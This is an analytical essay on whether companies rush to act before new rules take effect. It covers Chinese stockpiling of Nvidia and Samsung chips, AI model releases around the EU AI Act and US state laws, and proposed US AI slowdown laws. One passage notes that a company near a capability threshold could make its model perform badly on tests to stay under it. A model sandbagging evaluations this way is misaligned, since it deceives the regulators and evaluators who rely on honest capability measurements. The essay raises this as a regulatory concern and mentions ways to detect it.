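Modern AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which stores data close to the processor. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the US rules of 2022 and 2023 did not restrict sales of this memory to China as a whole, so Chinese companies could buy it in huge volumes until new controls came in December 2024. In August 2024, three people told Reuters that Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling Samsung's memory since early that year. One of them said China provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the first half of 2024 (Yang, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*). Measuring the rush would also require the share for earlier years.

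Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, for China to stay within the US export limits of October 2023. In 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in case the US restricted it too. According to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, they asked Nvidia for about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence, which stopped the shipments.

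Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* compares this with Nvidia's average sales to China over the previous year, about $4.3 billion a quarter. The excess over that average equals about eight months of normal sales.

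Deliveries rose far less than orders. Nvidia later reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the little over ten weeks of that fiscal quarter before the restriction. At the previous year's rate, its China sales of all products over that time would have been about $3.4 billion. The excess was around $1.2 billion, or a little less than one month of normal sales. It would be somewhat larger if the baseline covered only AI chips. Truck orders in 2026 also overstated the extra deliveries.

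Some of the extra demand came from growing use of AI rather than the controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular low-cost model in January 2025, and Tencent began building it into its WeChat app in February. But growing use does not explain why companies wanted a year's supply at once. An executive at one of them told Nikkei Asia that every major Chinese technology company had been stockpiling the chip.

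### Rules with and without warning

In October 2023 the US government published tighter export limits on AI chips and gave 30 days' notice. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for the year and was trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the limits took effect, according to Fortune (2023). About a week after the announcement, the government told Nvidia that the limits applied immediately. More than $5 billion of orders were at stake, so ending the notice period early probably prevented a large rush.

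The US controls of October 2022 also took effect within days or weeks. In the following year, China's share of sales fell at two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Lam Research, but rose sharply at ASML. The comparison is imperfect because the companies make different machines and the two governments restricted different things, but it fits the view that ASML's Chinese customers used their extra time to buy machines.

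Short notice prevents less stockpiling once buyers expect the next rule. The H20 restriction came without advance notice, but buyers had started preparing for it the year before. The United States had tightened its chip controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and each round gave buyers another reason to stock up on chips that were still legal. An engineer told Nikkei Asia that many large Chinese models still depended on more powerful Nvidia chips bought before earlier restrictions.

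### The EU AI Act's transition dates

The European Union's AI Act came into force on August 1, 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began to apply on August 2, 2025. Models put on the EU market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Releasing a model one day earlier therefore gave its developer two more years to comply, although the European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

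Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and whatever its developer later builds on that run generally counts as the same model. A different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

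These definitions could have made it fairly cheap to qualify. A developer with a newly trained model could have released an early version in July 2025 and improved it afterwards, much as shipyards laid keels in 2015 and built the ships later. The developer would still have had to complete the main training run, which is the expensive part.

The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A 2026 amendment delayed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most such systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must eventually make theirs comply. Companies may therefore rush to launch high-risk systems in late 2027. Rushing would help makers of products that rarely change more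 than makers of software revised every few weeks.

### Model releases around August 2025

The table lists the main language models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released around the EU and Californian dates, leaving out most small versions. Each release date is the day the company announced the model.

| Period | Releases |
|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | GPT-4.1 (April 14), o3 (April 16), Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 22) |
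| June 1–August 1, 2025 | o3-pro (June 10), stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 17), Grok 4 (July 9) |
| August 2–September 30, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss (August 5), GPT-5 (August 7), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 29) |
| October–December 2025 | GPT-5.1 (November 12), Grok 4.1 (November 17), Gemini 3 Pro (November 18), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24), GPT-5.2 (December 11) |
| January–February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 5), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 19) |

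Major releases did not cluster before August 2, 2025. Three came in the two months before that date, and two of those were versions of models that customers could already use. Three more came in the week after it, including GPT-5, OpenAI's most important release of the year. OpenAI missed the cut-off by five days, which suggests that the extra two years to comply were not worth much to it. However, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 might count as a continuation of an older model, in which case its developer had no need to hurry.

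Chinese developers were busier in July. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on July 11, Alibaba updated its Qwen3 models later in the month, and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 on July 28. A large AI conference in Shanghai at the end of July is a more likely reason than the Act. These companies published their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Act exempts such open models from much of the documentation unless they are in the most capable group. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by a standard estimate from its size and training data, which is well below the threshold for that group.

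The weak incentive explains most of this. A truck bought before a deadline can work for ten years or more, but a leading AI model is usually out of date within about a year. Its developer would soon need to comply for the next model anyway, so an early release saves one set of documents, but the company must still learn how to produce them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting the duties, and already published safety reports on many of their models.

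Competition also leaves AI developers little room to move releases ahead of a deadline. Releasing a model early usually wins customers, so developers already release as soon as they can. Releasing even sooner would mean selling a less finished or less tested model, and the damage from a bad launch could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Between those dates, the four companies released five major models in a single month, which at first makes SB 53 look like a better candidate for a rush before a deadline.

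SB 53 is still an unlikely cause of the late-2025 releases. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, regardless of when they released their models. Releasing a model in December avoided only the report required for new or substantially changed models, and these companies mostly published something similar already. Late 2024 was also busy, before SB 53 existed. OpenAI released the full o1 and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash within a week of each other that December. Press accounts described GPT-5.2 as a hurried response to Gemini 3. January 2026 was quiet, but three more major releases followed in February, so any gap after the law took effect was short.

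New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, gives developers even less reason to release models early. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports, which most of the companies it covers already have to produce in California. Its main addition for them is a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. That deadline will apply equally to models released before 2027.

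## What a rush before an AI slowdown law might look like

A slowdown law would restrict the training of new models or their use in research, which would give companies much more reason to act early than the AI laws now in force do. Congress has not passed such a law, but by late 2026 there were several detailed proposals, and the rush each might cause differs greatly.

### Proposals in late 2026

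On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi reprinted the text, with 1,224 signatures, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, complained that it played down the risk of human extinction.

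Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in September and published an outline of a law on November 30. It would apply only to companies building the most advanced models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
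- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block releases, training runs or internal uses that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
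- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei did not say where the thresholds should be. In September he had also suggested limiting the compute companies use for capabilities research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh describes the power to stop training runs as close to a licence to train.

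The waiting period limits recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has made the most specific proposals to limit compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with a temporary pause, during which companies could use their compute only to serve customers. Companies would then have to devote, for example, at least 70% of it to customers and 25% to published safety research. An alternative rule would bar AI models from assisting AI research until nine months after their training ended. In the long run, Lifland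 and colleagues would prefer a limit on the overall risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors.

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). They roughly estimated that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year, but they were not very confident in the plan's details.

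The Frontier Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities.

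### Objections and political prospects

Some critics think Amodei's plan would give too much power to officials and large companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who objected that Amodei had proposed no safeguards against bad regulators. Le Pogam also expected the big AI companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors.

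Others think it is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that they would restrain a company determined to game them. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI complains that Anthropic has lobbied for only minimal oversight, despite what Amodei's essays propose.

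A slowdown would probably shrink the US lead over China by less than the length of the slowdown, though a common objection is that China would catch up. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that even a month's delay to American releases could erode the lead, according to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*. But Chinese developers learn from American work, and a slower US frontier would give them less to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without that learning.

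Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. But President Trump would have to sign it, unless Congress overrode his veto. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". States could act sooner. The legislators who led the writing of three state AI laws have already urged companies to slow down together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

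The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as an unlawful limit on output. A joint promise by AI companies not to rush before a new law would probably carry the same risk, so they may need the government's help even to hold back during the notice period.

A federal law is still unlikely in the near future, so companies have little reason to rush yet. Bankruptcy filings in 2005 began to climb only when the reform was close to passing. AI companies might start somewhat earlier, because they plan large training runs months ahead, but they would probably wait for a bill with a clear date and a good chance of passing.

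### What companies could gain by acting first

The table lists likely qualifying acts. Most of the proposals do not say what they would exempt, so these are inferences from how each rule would work.

| Proposal | Likely qualifying act | Possible gain from acting early |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None | None, because it sets no limit |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Finishing a model's training, or first using it in research | Avoiding the wait for one model |
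| Power to block training | Starting a training run | Training a model that regulators might refuse |
| Nine-month minimum age for models used in research | Using newer models in research before the date | Faster research during the notice period |
| Cap on compute, or a pause | Doing the research before the date | Research that would otherwise have to wait until the limit ended |
| Ban on superintelligence | None, if existing systems are also banned | Little, unless Congress relents |

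Under Amodei's plan, suppose the law exempted models that companies had finished training before the effective date. Finishing a model one day early would avoid a wait of 60 to 90 days. But research would continue during the wait with the help of the previous model. If the new model would make research g times as fast, the progress lost during a wait of W days is

days of progress lost = W × (1 − 1/g)

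measured at the faster pace. If the new model made research 20% faster (an invented figure), a 90-day wait would cost 15 days of progress. If it doubled the speed, the wait would cost 45 days. The possibility of an extension would raise these figures, while Anthropic's own 14-day wait lowers the gain for Anthropic.

The exemption would also help with only one generation of models, because the next would have to wait. This should produce a small rush to finish models that were nearly ready, but developers would have little reason to start a new training run just to beat the date.

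Companies could be less careful in the rush if the exemption depended on when they first used a model in research. A company could then qualify by giving its researchers an untested model the day before the law took effect. This would take almost no money or compute, but it would expose the company to the risks that the wait was supposed to reduce.

Companies would have more to gain from rushing if regulators could block training, because a company could lose a whole model. If the law exempted training runs already under way, companies could start runs early and enlarge them later, much as shipyards laid keels early in 2015. Amodei's plan offers some protection against this because regulators could also block the internal use or release of the finished model. A company would then gain little from starting a run if it might never be allowed to use the resulting model.

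The capability thresholds work differently because they depend on how capable a model is. Once the law applied, a company near a threshold could stay below it by making its model perform badly on tests. Lifland and colleagues think evaluators could often detect this, for example by giving the model extra training on research tasks to see what it can really do.

Under the nine-month rule, a model finished just before the effective date would be as restricted as one finished just after. Companies could still use their newest models heavily in research until that date. They may have little room to increase that use, since Claude already writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker.

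A compute cap or a pause gives companies the strongest reason to act early, because research they finish before it takes effect cannot be undone. They gain more from rushing if they expect the limit to last longer. Lifland and colleagues think a US slowdown without China's cooperation could provide about a year of extra time at most. Companies that agreed with this estimate would expect to lose less than under a permanent cap.

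The proposed ban on superintelligence covers deployment as well as development, so a company that built such a system before the ban took effect could not legally deploy it afterwards. But the company might hope that Congress would make an exception for a system that already existed and seemed useful, much as the EU gave existing medical devices more time.

### How much extra research companies could do

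Compute would limit how much AI companies could speed up, as factory capacity limited truck makers in 2002. Leading AI companies already compete to train better models, so they probably have few useful chips idle. To speed up, they would mostly have to move compute away from other work.

Suppose a company normally uses 30% of its compute for training, and raises this to 60% for the six months before a law takes effect. These are invented figures. The extra training, in months of normal activity, is

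excess = (s₁ / s₀ − 1) × T

where s₀ is the normal share of compute, s₁ is the share during the rush and T is the length of the rush in months. Doubling the share for six months gives an excess of six months, so the company brings forward half a year's normal training compute.

That would not put it six months ahead in every respect. The company would have to take the compute from serving customers or from the experiments that show researchers how to train better models. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that final training runs accounted for a small share of research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Those companies could therefore greatly enlarge a final run by cutting back on experiments. But the larger model might not be much better, because the company would have learned less about how to train it.

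A cap on all capabilities research would leave less room for a rush, because both experiments and final training runs count towards it. Larsen and Dean describe a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers, while 7% is idle. The table applies the formula to a six-month rush by this company and compares the result with a one-year 15% cap, which would remove 9.2 months of normal capabilities research.

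| Compute moved into capabilities research | New share | Extra months of research | Share of the cap's effect offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All idle compute | 71% | 0.7 | 7% |
| All idle and half of customers' compute | 80.5% | 1.5 | 17% |
| All idle and all of customers' compute | 90% | 2.4 | 27% |

Even the middle case would be hard to achieve, because idle compute includes spare machines, equipment under repair and new chips that are not yet running, and halving service to customers would cost a lot of revenue. With only six weeks' notice, the same change would produce about 11 days of extra research.

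Companies could respond by buying more chips, but new data centres take a long time to build. Under a cap of 15% of compute, a company that doubles its total compute can do twice as much capabilities research. Chips bought early would therefore remain useful after the date, so an analyst could easily mistake ordinary expansion for a rush.

Even with limited compute, companies can save time by shortening safety tests, using a new model before the tests are finished or moving staff from safety to training. Competition makes this worse. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If one company took less care before a deadline, others might follow. This loss of care seems more dangerous than the extra research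 itself, at least when the notice period is short.

The companies do not yet seem to be rushing in autumn 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic postponed its next training run. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, but competition is enough to explain those releases. The companies' behaviour so far is not a good test of how they would respond to a law with a firm date.

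Lifland and colleagues warn of a related surge at the end of a slowdown. Unused compute could build up during an international agreement, and companies might then advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also worries that development could stop only to resume later in a worse position. Neither argument includes an estimate of a rush before a slowdown begins.

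### Ways to prevent a rush

A rule that takes effect immediately, like the United States' chip export limits of October 2023, gives companies no notice period. Congress cannot surprise companies this way, because it debates bills in public. It could instead backdate the law to cover training runs that began after a member introduced the bill, much as the IMO backdated its keel rule for the Canadian Arctic.

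Backdating a slowdown law would hurt companies that start a training run legally and later find they cannot use the model. Companies would also have to plan around bills that might never pass. The US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were legal at the time, so Congress would do better to restrict future use of the model than to punish its training.

Short notice also leaves less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues believe that the US government could require a slowdown almost immediately, but that preparation would make it more effective and less costly. A complete pause on capabilities research is fairly easy to check, but a rule that separates safety research from capabilities research needs trained auditors and clear definitions, which would be difficult to arrange quickly.

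Phasing in a limit reduces what companies gain by rushing before the first date, but it lets them do more capabilities research in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with about 5% of compute for published safety research and raising it to 25% once the system works. If the cap in Larsen and Dean's example fell from 64% to 15% in four equal quarterly steps, starting on the effective date, the company could do 3.4 more months of normal capabilities research over the first year than under an immediate 15% cap. That is more than the 2.4 months gained in the most extreme rush in the table. Preventing a rush is therefore not a good enough reason to phase in a cap, though doing so may still be sensible for practical reasons.

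Rewarding early compliance would give companies a reason to slow down before the deadline. The US sulphur dioxide programme did something similar by letting power plants save unused allowances. An AI law could give a higher compute limit to companies that reduced their capabilities research early.

But a company might use its saved allowance when AI is more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues argue that extra time is most valuable late in the process, when risks are higher and AI can help more with safety research. Faster reviews or lower fees might be better rewards. Any reward would also need a baseline from before the announcement, like the one in the sulphur programme, so that companies could not increase their research and then claim credit for cutting it.

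Developers would gain much less by finishing a model early if the law covered existing models as well as new ones. Shipowners could not escape the North American sulphur limit by building early, because it applied to existing ships too. The 60-to-90-day wait could start when training ended, even if that was before the law took effect. Under a 90-day rule, a model finished 30 days before the law took effect would then have to wait another 60 days once it did, and finishing a model just before that date would save almost no time.

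This would interrupt research that already depended on the newest models, and companies might have to rewrite software or repeat experiments with older models. A limit on releases would also affect customers, but Congress could reduce the effect on them by restricting the models' use only in capabilities research and letting customers keep the products they had.

Fees, like the penalties proposed for truck makers that miss the 2027 standard, could also limit the gain. But a rich AI company could pay the fee and continue research that Congress considered dangerous.

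### Signs of a rush

The earliest warning of a rush would come from a bill's effective date, its exemptions and whether it applies to existing models. A 90-day wait with no exemption for recent models should cause far less concern than a cap with a year's notice. The bill's progress matters too, particularly a vote in either house or a sign that the president would accept it.

The best direct measure would be the share of compute that each company uses for capabilities research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report this share regularly and let outside auditors check it. Reporting would need to begin well before a law was announced to establish a normal level. If the share rose sharply during the notice period, then fell below normal by more than the new limit required, that would be good evidence of a rush.

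Without such reports, outsiders cannot easily tell when companies start training models. Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing in October that it had postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the delay and the original start date. The filing offers some assurance, because false statements to investors can have legal consequences. Similar filings might reveal a decision to bring a training run forward, though probably too late to prevent it.

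A company moving compute away from customers might tighten usage limits, raise prices or delay products that need a lot of computing power. Growing demand can have the same effects, so these changes would be stronger evidence of a shift if several companies covered by the law made them at once while others did not.

Outside evaluators could check whether a company was working less carefully by recording how long it safety-tested each model before researchers began to use it, how many tests it skipped and whether it moved safety staff to other projects. A company that usually tested models for four weeks and cut this to one week just before the deadline would be rushing, even if its use of compute had not changed.
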